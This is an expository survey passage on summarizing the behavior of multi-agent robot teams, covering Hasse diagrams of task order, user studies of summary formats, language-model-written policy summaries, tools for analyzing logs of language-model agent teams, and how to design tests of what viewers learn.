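A *Hasse diagram* shows a partial order with as few arrows as possible. If there are arrows from A to B and from B to C, the diagram omits the arrow from A to C because the other two imply it.

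### From task lists to a diagram

In their 2025 paper, Boggess and colleagues build a Hasse diagram of the tasks a team completes in one episode. Shared tasks link the robots' records, much as messages do in Lamport's definition. The algorithm has four parts:

1. List the tasks that each agent completed, in order. Rewards and changes of state in the agent's record indicate when it completed a task.
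2. Create one node for each task and label it with every agent that took part. Agents that list the same task share its node.
3. Draw an arrow from a common starting node to each agent's first task, and from each task on an agent's list to the next.
4. Remove every arrow whose ends are still connected by a longer path.

Suppose agent 1 does A and then C, agent 2 does B and then C, and agent 3 does only D.

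| Agent's list | Arrows added | Agents at each new or shared task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A, C | start → A, A → C | A: 1; C: 1 |
| Agent 2: B, C | start → B, B → C | B: 2; C: 1 and 2 |
| Agent 3: D | start → D | D: 3 |

The finished diagram puts A and B before C but leaves A and B unordered, and D can come at any point. If tasks finish one at a time, A, B and C can occur in two orders (ABC or BAC), and D fits into any of four positions in each. The diagram therefore allows 8 of the 24 possible orders, while a timeline would show only one of those 8.

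No arrow is redundant in this example. If a fourth agent helped only with C, the third part of the algorithm would add an arrow from the start to C, and the fourth part would remove it because the path through A already connects the start to C.

Task C is also a good candidate for a clip. Agents 1 and 2 come to it from different tasks, so one may have to wait for the other. The diagram doesn't show waits, but readers can use it to find where they might happen.

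Each task needs its own label. For example, a robot might deliver to shelf A, then to shelf B, then to shelf A again. If both deliveries to A have the same label, the algorithm draws arrows from A to B and from B to A, forming a loop that can't represent an order in time. Numbering the deliveries avoids this.

### Order that no robot's list contains

The method can miss an order that the environment enforces. In the plan from the rescue team's chart, the robots' separate lists are:

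- **Aerial robot:** victim, fire
- **Ground robot 1:** obstacle
- **Ground robot 2:** victim, obstacle

The diagram has arrows from the victim to the fire and to the obstacle, but none between the obstacle and the fire. It therefore allows the team to fight the fire before removing the obstacle, which is impossible because the obstacle blocks the way. The arrow is missing because no single robot did both tasks, so no list contains their order.

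Pressure Plate, one of the environments in the 2025 paper, depends even more on this kind of order. According to Agents Lab's *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, each robot has its own plate and must stay on it to keep the door to the next room open. In the standard layout the rooms form a line, so the robots have to press the plates in sequence. But if each robot's list contains only its own plate, the diagram doesn't show any order among the plates. With six plates it would allow 720 orders, though only one is possible.

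Boggess and colleagues' results suggest that their diagrams miss much of the order of tasks in this environment. When they asked what a team of seven does after one of its six tasks, their program listed one task as certain to follow and five as possible. Since there are only five other tasks, each must have been unordered relative to the task they had asked about in at least one run.

A user who knows how the environment works could add the missing arrows by hand, such as one from the obstacle to the fire. If the robots exchange messages, Lamport's second rule would give more arrows. In a simulator, all the agents act in common time steps, so someone can also record exactly when each task ends. That gives the order of the tasks in one run, but it doesn't show which parts of the order were necessary.

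The same caution applies to the arrows already in the diagram. Agent 1 did A before C in this run, but it might have been able to do C first.

### The theorem and its limits

Boggess and colleagues prove that their diagram is correct and complete, each in a narrow sense, for a single episode. The diagram is correct if no path through it puts an agent's tasks in a different order from that agent's own list. It is complete if, for every agent, some path contains all of that agent's tasks in order.

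The algorithm is correct because no path can reverse the order in which an agent finished its tasks. Each arrow runs from one task an agent finished to the next, so every path leads forward in time.

The third part of the algorithm ensures completeness by giving each agent a path through its whole list. Each agent still has such a path after redundant arrows are removed, because the algorithm removes an arrow only if a longer path connects its ends. In the rescue example, the algorithm removes the arrow from the start to the obstacle, but ground robot 1's list is still on the path from the start through the victim to the obstacle. Ground robot 1 took no part in the rescue, so the victim doesn't count toward its list.

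The proof depends on agents finishing a shared task at the same moment. Suppose two robots share tasks A and B, but each records a task as complete when its own part ends. If one robot lists A before B and the other lists B before A, the arrows form a loop.

A correct diagram may also allow orders that the team couldn't follow, as with the fire and the obstacle. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the diagram shows cooperation either, because drawing each agent's list as a separate chain, with shared tasks repeated, would also satisfy both definitions. Viewers can see who works together because the algorithm merges shared tasks, which the theorem doesn't require.

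Most importantly, the theorem covers only one episode, so a diagram can be correct and complete for that episode and still give a viewer no information about what the same team does in another.

### How small the diagrams are

Boggess and colleagues tested the method on search and rescue, food gathering, warehouse deliveries and Pressure Plate. The agents saw up to four grid cells in each direction in Pressure Plate and one in the other tasks. They were trained with two methods, one in which agents shared experience while they learned and one in which each agent learned independently.

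No earlier method summarized decentralized teams, so the researchers adapted CAPS, the single-agent graph method, for comparison. Their version draws a graph of each agent's task sequences over 100 episodes and places the graphs side by side. The table shows the largest team in each environment, trained with shared experience.

| Environment | Agents | Tasks | Diagram: nodes | Diagram: arrows | Separate graphs: nodes | Separate graphs: arrows |
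|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7.88 | 534 | 525 |
| Food gathering | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10.83 | 723 | 714 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 1,274 | 1,270 |
| Pressure Plate | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 265 | 258 |

Independent training gave a similar contrast, with 8 nodes versus 350 in search and rescue, but it did not converge for the largest food-gathering and warehouse teams. Both summary methods processed 100 episodes in less than a second.

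The comparison makes the diagrams look more compact than they are. The diagrams average 8 nodes per episode, while the separate graphs use 534 nodes to cover 100 episodes together. For one episode, the separate graphs would need nine starting nodes and one node for each agent's part in a task, or 23 nodes if every task took two agents. Since all 100 rescue episodes produced different diagrams, showing them all would take 800 nodes, more than the separate graphs use.

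The separate graphs are probably also larger than they need to be. In each row of the table, their nodes outnumber their arrows by exactly the number of agents, as they would if each agent's graph were a tree, in which branches never rejoin. A tree repeats a task on every branch where it occurs, so merging equivalent situations would shrink it.

The arrow counts are more informative than the node counts, which only give the number of tasks plus one for the start. A diagram with 8 nodes needs at least 7 arrows. Extra arrows mark places where agents arrive at a shared task from different, unordered tasks. The rescue diagrams average 0.88 extra arrows and the food-gathering diagrams 1.83. The warehouse and Pressure Plate diagrams have none, so they never show agents coming together after separate work.

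A small diagram with so few connections can leave the order of tasks almost entirely undetermined. If four warehouse robots split 19 deliveries into lists of 5, 5, 5 and 4 and never work together, the diagram allows about 2.9 billion sequences of all 19 deliveries.

### When every run is different

Boggess and colleagues suggest running the team many times and showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. In the largest rescue setting, each diagram occurred only once, so the program would pick one arbitrarily. This isn't surprising, since there would be 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, ways to assign seven tasks to nine robots even if each task needed only one robot.

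Because all 100 runs produced different diagrams, the team almost certainly has no plan, at this level of detail, that it follows much more often than one time in twenty. A diagram with a true frequency of 5% would have a 96% chance of appearing at least twice in 100 runs. If all the team's diagrams were equally likely, there would have to be about 7,000 of them for an even chance of no repeats.

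The 100 rescue diagrams have only six different numbers of arrows, which the researchers take as a sign of regular structure. But the number of arrows is a poor way to group plans. In a second possible run of the earlier example, agent 2 does D after C, and agent 3 does nothing. The diagrams for both runs have five arrows, but the first allows 8 complete orders and the second only 2.

**Ignoring which agent did the work.** Researchers who study business processes have the same problem. A loan application may involve several offers, and its events form a graph much like a Hasse diagram. *Defining Cases and Variants for Object-Centric Event Data* (Adams, Schmitz and Schuh, 2022) treats two graphs as equivalent if they match in their activities, their connections, and the number of participants of each type, regardless of which individuals took part. For the rescue team, this would make the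 two ground robots interchangeable but keep them distinct from the aerial robot.

In records from a financial institution, 28,509 loan cases fell into 3,420 groups, the largest of which contained 11% of the cases. However, in simulated orders with many connected items, 8,159 cases formed 8,155 groups. Adams and colleagues suggest clustering for data like these.

Ignoring the agents' identities can also hide their roles. Suppose the team rescues the victim, clears the obstacle and has a ground robot fight the fire. With these labels, the graph is the same whether that robot or its partner helped with the victim. Someone about to take over one of the ground robots would need to know which one helped.

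A simple measure of the distance between two runs could count the pairs of tasks whose order changes and the tasks whose agents change. In the two runs above, D goes from unordered to last, which changes its order relative to A, B and C, and a different agent does it. These three order changes and one agent change give a distance of 4 out of a possible 10. A program could use the distances between all the runs to cluster them, then show the most central run in each cluster, labeled with the cluster's size.

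A summary could report order constraints that hold in many runs, such as "the rescue precedes the fire in 83 of 100 missions", instead of showing one representative run. *Efficiently Mining Frequent Closed Partial Orders (Extended Abstract)* explains that searching for frequent partial orders, unlike fitting one order to all the data, does not assume that the data follow a common trend. *Mining Actionable Partial Orders in Collections of Sequences* points out that this search can return too many patterns to use, so it ranks them by statistical significance.

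Ordering constraints that each hold in most runs can't always be combined into a single plan. If a team completes tasks A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, then "A before B", "B before C" and "C before A" each hold in two-thirds of the runs, but no single order satisfies all three.

### Answering questions from many diagrams

Boggess and colleagues also use the diagrams from many runs to answer questions, which doesn't require choosing a representative. If someone asks when agents 2 and 4 do task C, the program searches for the shortest rule that fits, as it does with the joint graph, but it also marks conditions whose order is unclear. For example, it might answer that A must be complete first and that B *may* need to be.

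For the nine rescue robots, the answer to one such question contained 9 certain conditions and 2 uncertain ones, while the separate graphs gave 54 conditions. For the warehouse team, the answer contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones, which accurately reflects the missing information but gives a person little they can use.

The program's answers to questions about what happens next can overstate how certain a task is to follow. The program labels a task as certain if it comes directly after the task in question in any of the diagrams, so a task that followed in one run out of 100 would appear under "will be completed next". Reporting the number of runs in which the task followed would correct this.

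In a study with 21 people, participants answered significantly more questions correctly with these explanations than with ones from the separate graphs, and rated these explanations higher on all seven qualities in the survey. Part of the improvement may come from the form of the questions, because at least some offered "maybe" as an answer, and people who saw only conditions that were certain had little reason to choose it.

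### Testing the summaries on people

A separate study with 20 people tested the summaries themselves. Each participant used both methods, in random order, and answered six questions with each. The questions covered which robots can do a task, which are most likely to do it, and whether one task must come before another. Participants earned bonuses for correct answers.

Participants got an average of 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a statistically significant difference. Response times were similar. Participants rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. That result is weak evidence on its own, because if the methods were equally good and the seven ratings independent, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one significant difference.

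Participants in the study saw a table of which robots did each task and a list of ordering rules in words, both derived from Hasse diagrams. They never saw the diagrams themselves, so the study doesn't show whether people can read them. This display showed the three most frequent plans from 100 runs, with their frequencies, and highlighted the first. The separate graphs highlighted each robot's most likely sequence. The two displays therefore differed in format as well as content, and a table may be easier to search than several graphs.

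Separate graphs can also mislead whatever their format. Suppose exactly one robot fights the fire in each mission, and it is ground robot 1 in 40% of missions, ground robot 2 in 30% and the aerial robot in 30%. Each robot's most likely behavior is to leave the fire alone, so a display that highlights the most likely sequence for each robot shows none of them fighting the fire. Boggess and colleagues suggest that this kind of mismatch helps explain the lower scores.

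Showing three whole plans avoids this error but works best when plans repeat. For the nine-robot rescue team, three plans would cover 3 of the 100 runs. A participant who used them to decide whether one task must *always* come before another would be ignoring the other 97.

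## Presenting a summary and testing what people learn from it

After choosing the moments, a designer must decide how to present them. Amir and colleagues suggest video for physical agents, such as home robots, and text or still pictures for agents without a body, such as a program that gives investment advice. The format can greatly affect understanding. Viewers of the rescue team's plan answered about twice as many questions correctly from a chart as from an animation.

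### Storyboards, videos and text for robot teams

*What did the Robot do in my Absence?* (Katuwandeniya, Tian and Kulić, 2024) compared three summary formats for operators who need to catch up after leaving robots alone for long periods. Thirty participants answered multiple-choice questions about 40-minute videos that robots had recorded while exploring tunnels and other underground spaces. Everyone did one task with only the raw video, which they could play at up to eight times normal speed, and three more with a storyboard of still images, a short video or a text summary.

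Half the participants received generic summaries. To make these, a network trained on human-made video summaries scored the importance of each frame. The storyboard contained 24 high-scoring frames that did not look alike, and the short video kept the most important 15% of the recording, about six minutes. The other participants typed their own queries. For each query, a program found the four images or six eight-second segments that matched it best. In both groups, another model wrote the text from the short video, so the text could not include anything missing from the video.

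The table converts the study's regression coefficients into the estimated share of correct answers.

| Format | Objects, generic | Objects, query | Events, generic | Events, query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storyboard | 50% | 72% | 28% | 50% |
| Short video | 29% | 51% | 64% | 82% |
| Text | 14% | 29% | 33% | 56% |

With the raw video alone, the estimates are 36% for objects and 51% for events. Queries did significantly better than the raw video, but generic summaries did not.

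Storyboards conveyed events poorly because still images can't show them unfolding. When asked whether the robot had knocked down a door, 12 of the 15 people with the generic storyboard answered "No" or "Not sure", although one of its images showed the fallen door. People had trouble counting objects from the videos. More than half of the participants counted one blue barrel instead of two, because the summaries tended to show only the more prominent one.

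However, each format seems to have had its own recording and questions, so some of the differences between formats may be due to how hard the questions were. The comparison between generic and query-driven summaries is more reliable because both groups answered the same questions.

A task with the raw video took about eight minutes on average, and queries also added more than two and a half minutes, partly because each summary took 9 to 23 seconds to generate. Participants finished about two minutes sooner with storyboards than with short videos, and more than three minutes sooner with text. They still disliked text, mainly because it gave them no evidence to check. The generic group liked video best, while the query group liked video and storyboards equally.

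Participants were significantly less confident with generic summaries than with the raw video, and some suspected that the summaries left things out. Viewers of HIGHLIGHTS clips did not have a full recording alongside the summary, and they did not show this caution.

Summarizing these recordings differs from summarizing a trained policy. The programs selected images by their content, without considering what else the robots could have done, so the method would work equally well on footage from remote-controlled robots. The study's questions were about the history of one mission, whereas a policy summary should help people predict what the team will do in other missions. In a simulator, a developer can also run a team hundreds of times and record every robot's exact position, while a camera on one robot may never show its teammates. The questions covered objects, movements and sequences of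 actions, and did not test whether viewers understood which robots worked together. The results do suggest using video to show events such as a joint lift.

### Letting a language model write the summary

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, had a language model describe an agent's policy in words. They tested the method on seven agents in simple grid worlds:

1. Run the agent for 50 episodes and use fixed rules to turn each observation and action into a sentence.
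2. Give the sentences and the rewards to a language model, along with a description of the task, and ask for a concise summary of the policy.
3. Generate ten summaries, represent the meaning of each as a list of numbers, and choose the one that is fifth closest to the average. The closest summaries tend to be too general and the farthest too specific.

Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked the model's summaries for invented statements. They watched two-minute videos of the agents, wrote their own summaries, and then judged any points in the model's summaries that they had not mentioned themselves. With partial matches counted as half, the model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of the model's. No student accepted the statement that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

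Two minutes of video covers only a small part of 50 episodes, so the experts may have rejected true statements about runs they had not seen. Counting is a better check where possible. For example, one summary gave the typical episode length as 15 to 25 steps, and the average over 500 episodes was 20.25.

Because the prompt describes the task, the model could also write a plausible account of a good agent's behavior without using the recordings. However, one agent in the study acted at random, and the model's summary of it described unstructured behavior, such as picking up keys and dropping them without using them, so the model was evidently using the recordings.

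Admoni and colleagues then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries of 20 clips in a study with 192 people. After watching a longer video of an agent, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behavior. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three agents, accuracy did not differ significantly between text and clips on any of the three questions, although people with the text were significantly more confident on one of them.

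The preference for text is the opposite of what Katuwandeniya and colleagues found, possibly because these participants had already watched the agent and wanted help interpreting it, whereas the robot operators wanted facts they could verify.

All seven agents acted alone. For a team, the captions would have to describe the robots at the same time step and in relation to each other. "Ground robot 1 waits" is not very informative, but "ground robot 1 waits at the obstacle while ground robot 2 is still at the victim" could reveal cooperation. A team would also produce more text to process. Fifty episodes of 20 steps produce 1,000 descriptions for one robot and 3,000 for three, not counting descriptions of how the robots relate to each other.

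Statements about coordination also need a comparison. Suppose the model writes that ground robot 1 waits for its partner at the obstacle. If the robot waits on 45 of 50 visits when its partner is absent and on 40 of 50 when its partner is present, the partner makes little difference to whether it waits. A program could count both cases and attach the numbers to the statement. Admoni and colleagues also propose showing a clip of each pattern, which would let viewers check the text against what the agent did.

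### Showing where two versions of a team differ

A developer who retrains a team may want a summary of what changed. Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm is a good starting point because it searches for states where two agents choose different actions.

Two agents' action values may be on different scales, so the algorithm first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1:

Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

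An agent's value for a state is its highest Q′ there, and V(s) is the sum of the two agents' values. If the agents end in states s₁ and s₂ a fixed number of steps after a disagreement, its importance is

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

Suppose the agents value s₁ at 0.9 and 0.8, and s₂ at 0.4 and 0.5. The totals are 1.7 and 0.9, so the importance is |1.7 − 0.9| = 0.8. If two cars pass a truck on different sides and end up in the same place, the importance is zero, even if each agent rated the other's choice as a mistake.

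The algorithm runs twice, once with each agent choosing the path, because the agent that chooses the path determines which states come up. The clips show both agents on screen at once so viewers can compare their choices.

The same procedure could compare the joint actions of two versions of a team. The main difficulty is that two versions of a large team would choose different joint actions in most states. If each of ten robots independently changes its action in 10% of states, the joint action changes in about 65% of them. Ranking the differences by importance would remove many trivial ones, and marking the robots whose actions changed would show viewers where to look.

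After a disagreement, each version should continue as a complete team. If one robot from the new version joined the old team, it might keep right in a corridor where its teammates keep left. The collision would show that the versions are incompatible, not that the new one is worse. (A test of mixed teams would still be useful to someone who plans to upgrade the robots one at a time.)

The importance score would miss this change in convention because both sides of the corridor lead to equally good states. A summary for someone who works alongside the robots should therefore reserve some clips for frequent disagreements, whatever their importance score, with a label such as "the new version keeps right in 48 of 50 meetings".

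### Finding passages in the logs of language-model teams

Teams of language-model agents also produce logs, mostly text, that are too long to read. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies on recording, organizing and analyzing such logs, all from 2024 or later. Some recent tools pick out parts of a log for people to inspect.

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides a log by whether the team is making progress. It is designed for teams in which a central agent assigns work to specialists. It prompts the system to classify each operation by whether it brought the task closer to completion, then joins consecutive operations with the same classification into a segment with a short summary. A long segment without progress suggests where the team got stuck.

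Twelve developers each had 20 minutes to diagnose a failed run. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the tool and 2.25 with a chronological log, and their confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.5 out of 5. There was no answer key, so some of the additional failures may not have been real.

The segments also depend on the agents' own assessment of their work. One participant noticed that the system had recorded progress when the agents had only found an article's web address again, without getting the information they needed from it. A reviewer who read only the segments marked as stuck would have missed this.

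*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that looks for places where one agent's work reaches another. The tool links each agent's reading of a shared file to the last time another agent wrote to it. In a research project that generated 13 million tokens (short pieces of text), it found 922 links among 131 agent sessions. Two-thirds of the links involved the folder with the team's manuscript, which gave reviewers a place to start.

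This is closer to selecting joint moments, since every link involves two agents. But an agent can open a file without using its contents, and the tool could not determine the purpose of 558 of the links. It also missed exchanges in direct messages.

The same tool uses a language model to label what the main agent was doing at each point. In this project, the model labeled each of 580 outputs five times, and about 82% received the same label every time. The tool marks the others as less reliable. An optional second check covers labels with low agreement, as well as a random sample, because a model can make the same mistake five times.

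Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, took real sessions with single coding agents in which a user had objected to something the agent did. They hid the objection and tested whether a monitoring program could identify the decision that prompted it. This also suggests a good way to test tools that summarize a team's behavior, where moments when an operator stepped in could take the place of the objections.

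### Testing what viewers learn

More recent studies confirm that viewers' opinions are a poor guide to whether a summary works. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Pac-Man agents with different goals, including one that tried to lose lives quickly. They asked 100 people to identify the goals from four kinds of explanation. People were right 53% of the time with videos and 23% to 35% of the time with the other kinds, compared with 25% for guessing. They were generally overconfident, and their accuracy did not correlate with how well they thought they understood an explanation.

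A clearer display can make people more confident in an agent's wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of steps that a web-browsing agent shows its user. In a test with 12 people, the new design helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. With it, they were also more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

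A test of a team summary could avoid these problems as follows:

1. **Fix the viewer's task before selecting any clips.** If viewers will supervise the team, ask them to predict what it will do. If they will join it, have them play. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, suggest counting conflicts in that case, such as two teammates attempting the same job or blocking each other's way.
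2. **Compare the summary with random clips of equal total length.** Use the same format and captions for both. Include a group that sees no summary, because people who know the task can guess some answers. Make several summaries with each method, since one odd clip can mislead everyone who sees it.
3. **Ask about coordination.** For the rescue team, questions could include what ground robot 1 does at the obstacle if its partner is late, which pairs of robots can rescue the victim, and how often the aerial robot fights the fire. Some questions should be impossible to answer from one robot's behavior alone.
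4. **Ask about situations that the summary does not show.** Set aside some recorded missions before making the summary and draw questions from them. If the team's behavior varies, run it repeatedly from the same situation and ask viewers how often it takes each course.
5. **Record confidence for every answer.** Percentages are easiest to compare with accuracy. If viewers are 85% confident on average but only 60% of their answers are correct, they are overconfident by 25 points. Katuwandeniya and colleagues asked for one rating per group of three questions, and some people who had answered "Not sure" to all three reported high confidence, apparently in their own uncertainty.

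The test also needs enough people. Suppose 60% of viewers would answer a question correctly after random clips and 75% after the selected ones. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 150 people in each group if each person answers one question. Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because someone who misunderstands the team is likely to get several answers wrong.
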